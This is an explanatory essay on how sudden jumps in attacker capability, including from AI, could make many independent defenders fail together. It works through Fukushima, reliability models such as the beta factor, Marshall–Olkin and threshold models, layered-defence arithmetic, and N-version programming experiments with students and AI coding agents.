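# Sudden capability jumps as a common cause of failure among distributed defenders

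## What does it mean for many defenders to fail from one cause?

In a distributed defence, many separate organisations or people provide protection, and none of them controls the others. Most protection against attack works this way. Banks and hospitals guard their own computers, volunteers and companies repair the software that others run, and governments watch for epidemics inside their own borders. The attackers are also scattered, and include criminal groups, the intelligence services of hostile states and, more recently, AI systems that can carry out much of an attack on their own.

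When each hospital defends itself, an attacker who defeats one still has to defeat the others. Those hospitals can take some of its patients, and their technicians can find out what happened and close the same hole in their own systems. This depends on the hospitals not all failing together, and some people who think about dangerous technology worry that a capability jump could make them do so. A capability jump is a rise in what an attacker can do that is large compared with the usual pace of change and arrives before defenders have adjusted. A new AI system could bring one, and so could a new mathematical technique for breaking codes. They argue that a large enough jump would defeat every defender, however many there were. Their opponents reply that defenders differ too much for one advance to defeat them all.

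The d/acc programme ("decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration") has the most at stake in this dispute. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, restated it in *d/acc* (2025), a year after first proposing it. It aims to speed up technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. These technologies cover physical safety, biology, computer security and the spread of false information. Buterin illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air, people carry pocket devices that detect the virus, and ordinary medical facilities make the vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people follow the basic advice on masks and staying at home, which, together with the filtering, is enough to make the disease die out.

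No one is in charge of this defence, and it still works if four people in ten ignore it. It can withstand a very large number of separate failures. It would do much worse against a virus that the detectors missed and the filters let through, because the same gap would expose everyone. The main alternative is central control, in which one authority decides who may build or use a dangerous capability. Buterin distrusts central control, partly because the authority itself can be the source of the danger.

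### Independent and correlated failure

Suppose that ten defenders each have a 10% chance of failing in any given year. If the failures are independent, meaning that one defender's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. Now suppose that the only cause of failure is one that makes all ten fail at once, and that it has a 10% chance of occurring each year. Each defender still has a 10% chance of failing, but the chance that all ten fail in the same year is now one in ten.

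Inspecting a single defender would not reveal which of these two worlds it is in. The average number of failures is also the same in both, one a year. The two worlds differ in how the failures cluster. If defenders fail independently, none fail in about 35% of years, one or two fail in about 58%, and five or more fail roughly once in 600 years. If they fail from a single cause, long stretches pass without any failures, and then all the defenders fail in the same year. Those quiet stretches are misleading, because ten years of records would have about a one in three chance of showing no failures.

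Most real cases lie between complete independence and complete dependence. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, express this with conditional probability. Two items have a positive dependence when the failure of one makes the failure of the other more likely, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), where A and B are the two failures.

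Even a small shared risk can make joint failure much more likely. If ten defenders each have a 10% annual risk of failure, and a tenth of that risk comes from a shared cause while the rest is independent, all ten fail together about once in a hundred years. That is a hundred million times as often as under full independence. Adding ten more defenders barely changes the rate of joint failure, because the shared cause affects them too. Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, and one of the industrial checklists that Rausand and Lundteigen describe yields values between 1% and 10% for sensors. Engineers who use this method make a crude assumption, which matters later, that a shared cause always disables every component.

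### The generators at Fukushima Daiichi

Engineers have long distrusted redundancy, the provision of spare components, when the spares have something in common. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term as failures of several items, otherwise considered independent, that result from a single cause, and notes that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*, a textbook chapter, explains that a shared cause turns several backups into a single point of failure, and that a classical reliability calculation may then "dangerously underestimate risk".

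The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant on 11 March 2011 shows how one cause can make many defenders fail. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the plant needed electricity to run and monitor its cooling systems. It had lines from the national grid, backed up by thirteen emergency diesel generators and then by batteries. According to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), the earthquake that day cut the plant off from the grid by collapsing a transmission tower and badly damaging a substation. The diesel generators started within about a minute, as designed, and cooling continued.

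The tsunami began to arrive about 41 minutes after the earthquake. *Factors of the Accident*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, gives a flood height of 14 to 15 metres at a site about 10 metres above the sea. The water reached pumps, electrical panels, batteries and generators. Within five minutes, five of the plant's six units had lost their alternating current, and three of those soon lost battery power too. Workers took batteries from vehicles to get instruments working again.

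The plant did have some diversity, meaning differences in design, supplier or method between protections, so that what defeats one may not defeat another. Ten of the thirteen generators sat in basements and relied on seawater pumps at the shoreline for cooling. The other three were air-cooled. Two of these stood on a ground floor, but the flood disabled them too because their switches and other components were in the basement. The third, in a separate building on higher ground, survived. It kept unit 6 supplied with power and, by the next morning, also supplied unit 5 through a connection that workers had installed overnight.

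The earthquake cut the grid and caused the tsunami that disabled the backups, so the main power supply and its backups failed from one cause, less than an hour apart. The plant's emergency procedures were written only for accidents that began with internal faults, and they did not cover the loss of all power.

One dramatic accident could mislead readers about how complete such failures usually are. *Lessons Learnt from Common-Cause Failure of Emergency Diesel Generators* (2018), from the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency, is a better guide to typical cases. It covers 224 events from 1977 to 2012, reported by organisations in eleven countries, in which a shared cause affected a group of backup generators. In 23 of them, about 10%, every generator in the group failed completely. In another 16, at least two failed but not all. Far more often, the shared cause stopped one generator and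 impaired others, or weakened the whole group without stopping any.

A shared cause does not always disable every machine, even when the machines are similar or identical, so assuming that it does would overstate the danger. But one event in ten did disable every generator, far more than would be expected if the generators failed independently. The agency collected only events with a shared cause, so the 10% does not measure how often generators fail for unrelated reasons. The generators also faced no attacker, who may seek out the machines that still work.

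### Common causes and cascades

Several failures can also form a cascade, in which one failure triggers the next. Common cause failures, by contrast, result from a single event and "are not consequences of each other", according to an international technical report reproduced in *Common Cause Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* uses the electricity grid as its model of a cascade. The loss of a few components weakens the system and makes further losses more likely, until a small fault becomes a widespread blackout, which may then disrupt transport, communications and water supply.

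Fukushima involved both a common-cause failure and a cascade. The water reached each generator separately, and no generator caused another to fail. The loss of power then started a chain of failures. In unit 1, it triggered fail-safe logic that shut down the condenser cooling the reactor. The fuel overheated and produced hydrogen, which exploded, and the debris damaged a mobile generator and the lines workers were using to inject seawater.

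Common cause failures and cascading failures need different remedies. *Safety barriers against common cause failure and cascading failure*, a literature review, distinguishes barriers against common causes, which remove whatever couples the components, from barriers against cascades, which stop a failure from spreading. In computer security, a company can keep out malicious software that is spreading through its suppliers' networks by disconnecting from them, but this does nothing against attackers who already have a new way into the program it runs on its own machines. As a rough test, a mass failure was a cascade if isolating the victims from one another beforehand would have saved them.

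Some events will still be hard to classify. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that there is no standard definition, even though such failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that rely on redundancy. Definitions differ on timing, for example. Many require the failures to happen at once or within a short interval, and Rausand and Lundteigen cite one that uses a critical period, such as the length of a flight. For hospitals or software companies, the sensible period is the time they take to recover. Ten hospitals that fail over the course of a month count as failing together if each needs three months to recover.

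Rausand and Lundteigen also split a shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic reason for the failure, and a coupling factor, which is the property that makes several items vulnerable to it. At Fukushima, the root cause was the tsunami, and the coupling factor was that nearly every generator depended on something within reach of the water. In the dispute about distributed defence, the root cause is the capability jump, and the coupling factor is whatever the defenders have in common. The two sides disagree mostly about how much the defenders have in common.

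### The two positions

Some people expect a sudden jump in capability to defeat all defenders because organisations choose their protection in similar ways. A defender's strength is the level of attacker capability above which it fails. Organisations set this level by looking at the attackers they already face, and few pay for much more protection than present threats seem to justify. Their strengths therefore cluster, however many organisations there are and however different they look from outside. A jump that exceeds the top of the cluster defeats them all within the same short period, leaving nobody to take in patients from failed hospitals or write software fixes. Shared equipment makes this worse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that if essential institutions depend on shared AI models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated.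 On this view, adding defenders of the same kind doesn't help, and the only remedy is to keep the new capability from attackers, so the argument is used to support central control.

Advocates of diversity think it is a mistake to picture a capability jump as a rising flood, which fills every basement below a certain height. An attack works on particular programs, organisms or habits, so a technique that opens one system may be useless against its neighbour. Attackers with greater general skill still have to turn it into a separate method for each design, which takes time and gives the next target a warning. Advocates expect some defenders to fail, perhaps many, but they think the losses will be limited and local enough for the rest to help with recovery, as one generator on high ground ended up supplying two reactors. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar argument about human extinction, that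 populations live far apart and in differing circumstances, and that some could adapt even after severe disruption.

For the first of these views to be right, the jump must be large compared with how widely defence strength varies from one defender to another. Even an advance that looks enormous compared with what attackers could do last year may leave a tenth of the defenders untouched, if the strongest are far ahead of the rest. The new ability must also work across designs, either because it is very general or because the designs all rely on the same component or assumption, such as an encryption method or a software library. And attackers must obtain the ability and use it against most of their targets before those targets can adjust.

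The case for diversity depends on defenders differing in the parts that are attacked. Fukushima's air-cooled generators would have been a good safeguard against a failure of the seawater pumps alone, but two of the three were hardly better protected from a flood than the other generators. Twenty hospitals with twenty brands of firewall gain little from the variety if all of them use the same encryption library. The case also depends on attackers having to pay again for each new design they attack. This partly assumes that skilled labour is expensive, and AI systems that supply it cheaply would weaken that assumption. Defenders who escape at first also need time to make repairs. A hospital spared in the first week because its records system is unusual gains little if attackers learn that system in the second week and the repair takes a month.

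## How does a jump in attacker ability make separate defences fail together?

The two sides of this dispute can accept the same probability model but disagree about the numbers to put in it. The model puts each defender's strength, S, and the attackers' capability, A, on one scale. Each defender fails in a given year if A is greater than its S, and all defenders face the same A.

The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology*, a page on a method for quantifying cyber risk, defines vulnerability as the probability that a threat's capability exceeds the strength of the resistance to it. Nuclear engineers have had a similar model since the 1970s. *Extended Common Load Model* (Mankamo, 2017), a report for the Swedish nuclear regulator, describes a group of components that all bear the same load, each of which fails if the load exceeds its own resistance. In a distributed defence, the attackers'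 capability corresponds to the load.

Suppose that the defenders' strengths are independent random draws. For any given value of A, the defenders then fail independently. If 2% of defenders have strengths below A, each has a 2% chance of failing, whatever happens to the rest. But nobody knows A in advance, and one defender's failure is evidence that A is high, which makes other failures more likely. Failures are therefore correlated overall, even if the defenders have no contact and share no equipment.

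Let F(a) be the share of defenders whose strength is below a. If the attacker's capability is a, all n defenders fail with probability F(a)^n. The overall probability of joint failure is the average of F(A)^n over the values that the attacker's capability, A, might take. If defenders failed independently, this probability would be the average failure rate raised to the nth power. The true probability is never lower than that, and it is far higher if A is usually low and occasionally very high.

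Lenders use the same structure to estimate how many borrowers will default together. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (2026) describes the Vasicek model, in which a borrower defaults when a weighted sum of a shared economic factor and a random factor specific to that borrower falls below a threshold. Defaults are independent for any given state of the economy, but correlated overall because the same economy affects every borrower. According to *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024), this threshold form can represent any model in which defaults are independent given some shared risk.

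### A worked example

Suppose a hundred defenders have strengths that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them have strengths between 2 and 4. Attackers have a capability of 0 in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 1% chance that it jumps to 6.

In an ordinary year, only defenders more than three standard deviations below the mean fail. That is about 0.13% of defenders, or roughly one failure among the hundred every seven years. If attacker ability jumps by three standard deviations, half the defenders fail, and if it jumps by six, 99.9% fail.

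Averaged over ordinary years and jump years, each defender's annual risk is about 1.1%. If a hundred such defenders failed independently, the chance that all of them failed in the same year would be about 10^-195. In the model, that chance is about 0.9%, or once in 115 years. This is the 1% chance of a jump, slightly reduced because at least one defender might be strong enough to survive it.

The correlation between two defenders' failures is about 0.88, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means the defenders always fail or survive together. It equals the variance of Q, the shared failure probability, divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average of Q. This follows from a result in *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022), that the probabilities of joint failure are the moments of Q, meaning the averages of its powers.

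A second group has a hundred defenders whose strengths have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. They face the same attackers. The table gives the share of each group that fails at different levels of attacker capability.

| Attacker capability | Narrow group (mean 3, standard deviation 1) | Wide group (mean 9, standard deviation 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary year) | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.4% |
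| 3 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 9 | over 99.99% | 50% |

In ordinary years the two groups have the same failure rate, because the attackers sit three standard deviations below the mean in both. A jump of 6 is six standard deviations for the narrow group and only two for the wide one, so the attackers then defeat 99.9% of the narrow group and 16% of the wide one. The chance that the whole wide group fails in one year is about 10^-82, and the pairwise correlation drops to about 0.08. Because the effect of a jump depends on its size relative to the spread of defences, it would take a jump of 18 to do to the wide group what a jump of 6 does to the narrow one.

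The comparison makes variety look more useful than it is, because the wide group is also three times as strong on average. If the mean stayed at 3 while the standard deviation rose to 3, the jump would defeat 84% of defenders instead of 99.9%, but 16% would now fail in every ordinary year, which few hospitals would accept. Variety in strength helps only if some defenders are much better protected than they currently need to be, and that extra protection costs money.

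### What quiet years can reveal

A regulator with both groups' records could not tell the groups apart until the attackers' capability changed. While capability stays at 0, failures are independent, so each group would have occasional failures with no sign of correlation. The chance of no jump is 90% over ten years and 37% over a century.

Small changes in capability would be more informative. A rise from 0 to 1 multiplies the narrow group's failure rate by 17 and the wide group's by about 3. *Temporal Coarse-Graining of Latent Default-Probability Paths Generates Effective Default Correlation* (2026) makes a related point about loans. If a shared default probability drifts over time, records pooled over the whole period show correlated defaults. So a regulator could learn something from whether failures cluster when attackers improve a little. Projecting from a rise of 1 to a rise of 6 would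 still rely on the shape of the bell curve where nobody has data.

Nuclear engineers see the same problem in real components. Mankamo's main example is a group of ten valves that helped to release pressure at the Olkiluoto 1 and 2 reactors in Finland. Each valve had an estimated 4% chance of failing when needed. If the valves failed independently, all ten would fail together about once in a hundred trillion demands, but Mankamo estimated the chance at about 0.1%. Most of the benefit of redundancy came from the first five valves, since the chance that a given five would all fail was already down to 0.17%.

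Mankamo gets this pattern by splitting the load into two parts. A base load varies modestly from one demand to the next, and a rare extreme load represents causes such as environmental shocks, hidden design faults and systematic maintenance errors. The extreme load, which corresponds to the jump in the worked example, accounts for only 7.5% of single-valve failures but about 97% of the cases in which all ten fail.

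The evidence for that crucial part was very thin. The record covered 34 tests and demands and, after weighting for uncertainty, contained a twentieth of one event in which all ten valves failed. Mankamo warns that with so little data, the best statistical fit may have no extreme load at all, and the answer then depends heavily on what the analyst assumed beforehand. But Mankamo also reports that wherever the statistics have been good enough to check, real components have shown a marked extreme part. Valves don't face attackers, so this finding applies to defences against them only by analogy, but it is a reason not to treat a record without joint failures as evidence that defences are independent.

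### The beta-factor and Marshall–Olkin models

Engineers more often use simpler models of common cause failure. If q is each component's failure probability and β, the beta factor, is the shared fraction of it, the probability that all n components fail is

P(all n fail) = βq + (1 − βq)[(1 − β)q]^n

The first term is the chance that the shared cause makes them all fail, and the second is the chance that every component fails for its own separate reason. For the narrow group, q is 1.1%. Setting β to 0.88, to match the correlation, gives about a 1% chance of joint failure, close to the threshold model's 0.9%.

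The same procedure gives badly wrong results for the wide group. With q at 0.29% and β at 0.08, the formula predicts that all hundred defenders fail together about once in 4,000 years, while the threshold model gives a probability of 10^-82. The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables everything, so it cannot describe an event that defeats only 16% of defenders. It suits people who expect a jump to defeat everyone, because it assumes that outcome. Mankamo makes a milder criticism, that most rival models become too pessimistic about large joint failures when data are scarce. Lewis (2001), in *A load-capacity interference model for common-mode failures in 1-out-of-2*, connected the two approaches for a pair of redundant units by expressing the beta factor in terms of the distributions of load and capacity, so that the spread of strengths determines β.

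The other standard model describes when components fail as well as whether they do. Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, imagined a system of two components exposed to fatal shocks that arrive at random. Some shocks strike the first component, at rate λ1, others strike the second, at rate λ2, and a third kind strikes both, at rate λ12. If X and Y are the components' lifetimes, then

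P(X > s, Y > t) = exp[−λ1·s − λ2·t − λ12·max(s, t)]

For the first component to survive until time s and the second until time t, each must avoid its own shocks until then, and no shared shock can occur by the later of the two times. The correlation between their lifetimes is the rate of shared shocks as a fraction of the total shock rate, λ12 / (λ1 + λ2 + λ12). Marshall and Olkin give the example of two jet engines, one of which explodes and destroys the other.

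They also worked out a version in which shocks are not always fatal, and it leads to the same formula. The shared rate λ12 becomes the rate of shared shocks multiplied by the chance that such a shock kills both components. This version fits capability jumps well. In the worked example, both groups of defenders face jumps at a rate of one a century. Two defenders from the narrow group almost always fall to the same jump, so their shared rate is also about once a century. For two from the wide group, it is about once in 4,000 years.

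Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, call the Marshall–Olkin distribution the canonical model of common shocks and treat two models from nuclear safety analysis as special cases of it. In the lethal-shock model, a shock disables every component. In the binomial failure rate model, each component has the same chance of failing in a given shock, independently of the others. In the threshold model, that chance is the share of defenders whose strength is below the attackers' new capability, which is 99.9% in the narrow group and 16% in the wide one.

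Marshall and Olkin also showed that correlation makes a system less safe if it needs only one working component, but safer if it needs all of them. Hospitals that can take in one another's patients are the first kind of system. Laboratories that all hold the same dangerous secret are the second kind, since one leak is enough to reveal it. If a hundred laboratories had the risks of the narrow group, the secret would have an 86% chance of surviving a given year, compared with 32% for independent laboratories with the same average risk. Independent laboratories do worse because their leaks would be spread over many years, so more years would have at least one.

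### More attacks and better attacks

Attackers can gain by making more attempts or better ones. The difference matters a great deal for layered defence, in which an intruder must get past several barriers, such as a password, a firewall and a monitoring system, to reach a single target. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers but nobody says what a layer is worth. Andrew Lohn, a security researcher, has tried to work this out in *Defense in Depth* (2019) and, with AI in mind, in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025).

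Suppose that each of n layers fails with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n, and the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers of defence face five attacks, and each layer fails 43% of the time. The breach risk L is only about 0.001. If the number of attacks rises to five million, 27 layers are enough to keep the risk at that level. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can make up for exponential increases in independent attacks.

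Better attacks are much harder to defend against than more attacks. If attackers improve so that each layer fails 90% of the time, and they still make only five attempts, the defender needs 81 layers to keep the risk at 0.001. With the original ten layers, the chance of a breach is 88%. Even the 27 layers that would have withstood five million of the old attacks have a 26% chance of letting at least one of the five new ones through.

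The number of layers needed is roughly ln(N/L) / ln(1/p), where N is the number of attacks and p is the failure rate per layer. Because N is inside a logarithm, multiplying it by a million adds a fixed number of layers for a given p. But as p approaches 1, ln(1/p) shrinks towards zero, so the number of layers grows without limit. At a failure rate of 99% per layer, the same five attacks require 848 layers. Lohn's optimism is mostly about N. The paper also says that AI might invent better tactics than humans and so raise p, and that weakening the defences has the same effect as an exponential increase in attacks.

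In the threshold model, a capability jump raises p for every layer at once. The same arithmetic applies to separate defenders if harm follows only when all of them fail, so adding defenders protects well against many ordinary attacks but poorly against a few attacks of a new quality. Suppose p is 0.43 in ordinary years and 0.9 in the one year in a hundred when a jump occurs. Ten layers then have an annual breach risk of about 1%, and jump years account for nearly nine tenths of it.

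Lohn's formula assumes that layers fail independently. The 2019 paper relaxes this assumption with a dependence factor, f, which multiplies the chance of joint failure once for each additional layer. If f is 1.5, the breach risk in the ten-layer example rises from 0.1% to about 4%. Lohn found that dependence weakens defences made of many weak layers the most, because they rely most on multiplying the layers' failure probabilities.

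The 2019 paper also treats similarity among attackers as reassuring, because a defence that stops one will probably stop others like it. According to the 2025 paper, worms and botnets "typically all fail or all succeed" against a given target. This is reassuring for one organisation with good defences, but among similar organisations it is how common cause failure happens, since a worm that gets into one can get into the rest. If AI agents each devised their own attack, stopping one would no longer be a good sign that a defence would stop the others, yet many defences could still fail together because all the agents could draw on the same improved model.

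Attackers who learn from their failures need far fewer attempts. In the ten-layer example, attackers whose attempts are independent need about 4,600 tries on average to get through. If a layer stays open to an attacker who has beaten it once, Lohn's formula, n(1 − p)/p, gives only about 13 failed attempts. The defender then hopes to detect one of those attempts. Lohn calculates that 15 layers, each taking about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt, would keep the risk that any of a hundred thousand such attackers gets through below 5%. Doubling the number of attackers raises that risk to about 9%. Doubling p, so that a layer takes about 10 attempts, makes a breach practically certain.

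### Where the threshold model breaks down

The 1% chance and the jump of 6 are invented numbers. The probability that everyone fails is roughly proportional to the probability of a jump, so a reader who thinks jumps of this size happen once in a thousand years should expect the narrow group to fail completely about once in 1,100 years. The probability of a jump is an input to the model, and Mankamo's valves suggest that we can't estimate it from past failures.

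The chance of total failure also depends heavily on the few strongest defenders. If each member of the narrow group had a 2% chance of being beyond the reach of any attacker, perhaps because it still keeps paper records, the annual chance that all hundred fail would drop from 0.9% to about 0.1%, yet a jump would still defeat about 98% of them. Adding more defenders has a similar effect. Among ten thousand defenders like those in the narrow group, about thirteen would survive the jump, so total failure becomes almost impossible. But the chance that all fail doesn't show whether enough defenders survive to meet the system's needs. Thirteen hospitals could not treat the patients of ten thousand, though thirteen copies of a vaccine recipe might be plenty.

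Treating defenders' strengths as separate draws leaves out the weaknesses they share. Mankamo's equations suggest a way to include them. A component fails if its shared and private stresses together exceed its shared and private resistances. Moving all the shared terms to one side shows that a fall in shared resistance has the same effect as a rise in shared load. The discovery of a flaw in a software library that every defender uses is therefore a capability jump, even if no attacker has become more skilled.

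The same rearrangement puts luck on the private side, where it adds to the spread. A defender may survive because an attacker was unlucky. This protection weakens when attempts take little effort, because the attacker can keep trying until one gets lucky. If the luck of each attempt follows a bell curve, the best of a million attempts will typically be almost five standard deviations better than the average one. Making more attempts can therefore produce a better attack, although the gain grows slowly.

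The model also assumes that attackers try every defender within the year, that no failure makes another more likely, and that defenders do not change their defences. It is too pessimistic if attackers have limited time or interest, because they would leave some targets alone, and too optimistic if one failure sets off others, as happened after the flood at Fukushima. Delay and repair can help either side, depending on whether defenders close the gap before attackers reach them.

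The most disputed simplification is that capability lies on a single scale, so an attacker who can defeat a strong defender can also defeat every weaker one. Advocates of diverse defences reject this, and their argument depends on capability having several dimensions.

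## When does diversity among defenders keep failures local?

In *CyberInsecurity* (September 2003), Geer, Pfleeger and five other computer security specialists warned that industrial societies depended too heavily on one company's software. They reported that Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Nearly all personal computers therefore ran the same operating system and had the same flaws. They compared this to a farm that plants a single crop, which one blight can destroy.

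"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" distinguishes between having spare computers and having different kinds of computers. Spares protect a hospital when one machine breaks by chance, but they don't help if an attack can reach them all and they share the flaw it uses. The hospital then needs more than one kind of computer, so that no single attack works everywhere. The paper gives the example of Slammer and Nimda, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that spread quickly because their makers had to guess so little about the computers they would meet. It proposes that no operating system be allowed to run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government.

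The paper's claim that this rule would eliminate the risk of monoculture goes too far, because one flaw could still disable half an industry. Nimda could spread through any of five flaws, so a worm that exploited one flaw in each of two operating systems might reach every machine. The paper's publisher was also a trade association that had warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft. The paper relied on examples and did not count how many flaws different operating systems share.

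### Flaws that operating systems share

Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, counted the flaws that affected more than one of 11 operating systems from four families (Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD). They used 18 years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, from 1994 to 2011. Most of the 55 possible pairs of systems shared relatively few flaws, and the researchers concluded that choosing systems carefully could eliminate or greatly reduce shared flaws.

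Some critical services run on several computers and keep working correctly as long as an attacker controls only a minority of them, usually less than a third. A service with four computers can tolerate one compromised computer, so attackers have to break into two. Since the operators would repair every known flaw, attackers need a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could repair it. One zero-day gives attackers access to all four computers if they are identical, but if the computers share no flaws, attackers need two, and someone may repair the first while the attackers are still looking for the second.

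A capability jump would weaken this protection even if the systems shared no flaws. Defenders make repairs in the time between one zero-day and the next, and attackers who could find a dozen zero-days in a week would leave them little time. The database also lists only the flaws that people have found, so two operating systems with no recorded flaw in common may still share one that only a much better searcher would notice. However, Garcia and colleagues may have underestimated the protection, because they assumed that a single attack would work against every system with a shared flaw. In practice, attackers may have to write a separate one for each.

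### Why separately built programs fail on the same inputs

Engineers had already tried to produce diversity on purpose. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without consulting one another, in the hope that their versions will fail independently. The computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 airliner used a simpler form of this. Two separate programs controlled the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if they disagreed.

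Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why this hope was likely to fail. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that if a program gives a wrong answer to an input, it will do so every time until someone repairs the fault. The uncertainty is about which input will come next. Some inputs are also harder than others, meaning that more teams will have got them wrong.

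Let θ(x) be the probability that a version written by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. For any one input, two teams fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = m² + Var(θ)

where m is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty from one input to another. The term m² is what full independence would give. The variance can't be negative, so two separately written versions fail together at least as often as independent ones would, and they match the independent figure only if every input is equally hard. In the threshold model of capability jumps, an attacker capability common to all defenders has the same effect as the difficulty of the input does here.

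Suppose that 2% of inputs are hard, and that each version independently fails on half of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on 1% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would both fail on 0.01% of them. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.5% of all inputs, or 50 times as many.

Voting among three such versions would gain nothing, because at least two of them would be wrong on half the hard inputs, just as one version alone would be. Eckhardt and Lee derived a condition for several versions to be better than one, which in this example is that each version fails on fewer than half the hard inputs. If each failed on a fifth of them, a vote would roughly halve the failure rate. The benefit is much larger when only one version needs to be right. Even with a 50% failure rate on hard inputs, ten versions would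 all fail together on only about one input in 51,000.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They let the versions come from different methods of development, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If method A has difficulty θA and method B has difficulty θB, then

P(both fail) = mA × mB + Cov(θA, θB)

where mA and mB are the average failure rates. The variance has become a covariance, which measures how far the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. A covariance can be negative. If the two methods struggle with different inputs, their versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

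Suppose that in the example 2% of inputs are hard for each method. If the same inputs are hard for both, the joint failure rate stays at 0.5%. If a quarter of the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other, the rate falls to 0.125%. If the overlap is only what chance would produce, the rate is 0.01%, the same as if the two versions failed independently. If there is no overlap, they never fail together.

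*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the first model as covering natural diversity, where each team works however it chooses, and the extension as covering forced diversity, where a higher design authority requires the teams to work differently. Forced diversity is hard to apply to a distributed defence, which has no higher authority. Hospitals that choose for themselves will tend to choose the same popular products for the same good reasons. The limit on operating systems that Geer and colleagues proposed would force diversity, but a government would have to enforce it.

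Both models assume that inputs arrive at random, but attackers search for hard ones. If every input in the example were hard, each version would fail half the time and two would fail together a quarter of the time, so failures would be uncorrelated but more frequent. Attackers may also keep looking until they find an input that defeats every version, so the worst inputs matter more to defenders than the average ones.

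### Twenty-seven programs for one missile-defence problem

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped debug, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more random inputs and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

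Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct on paper but gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie in a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so distance between the teams didn't prevent them. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software also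 made several of the common mistakes.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused the critics of making inaccurate statements about their work. Their conclusion was narrower than its reputation suggests. They rejected the assumption that versions fail independently for one small program, and wrote that this did not show that N-version programming doesn't work.

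Their own data show how much diversity can help. The versions failed on average about 700 times each in the million tests. Based on how many versions failed on each input, a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed about 37 times, compared with about once if the versions had failed independently. Diversity therefore cut failures by a factor of 19, while an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of more than 600.

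An attacker who could choose inputs, and knew which of the million caused the most versions to fail, could have defeated eight of the 27 versions with that one input. With a separate input for each version, the attacker could have defeated 21. Diversity limited what an attacker could do with one discovery, but gave much less protection against an attacker with many.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 configurations, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those then made no mistakes in a million tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

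The ratio of 3.7 is misleadingly low compared with the students' ratio of ten, because one very poor version, with more than 10,000 failures, accounts for about three quarters of the expected joint failures. The 21 versions that failed at all form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. In most of those 121 pairs, the two versions came from different coding tools, and in many they were written in different programming languages. The usual cause was a single error in geometry. The program had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many versions computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

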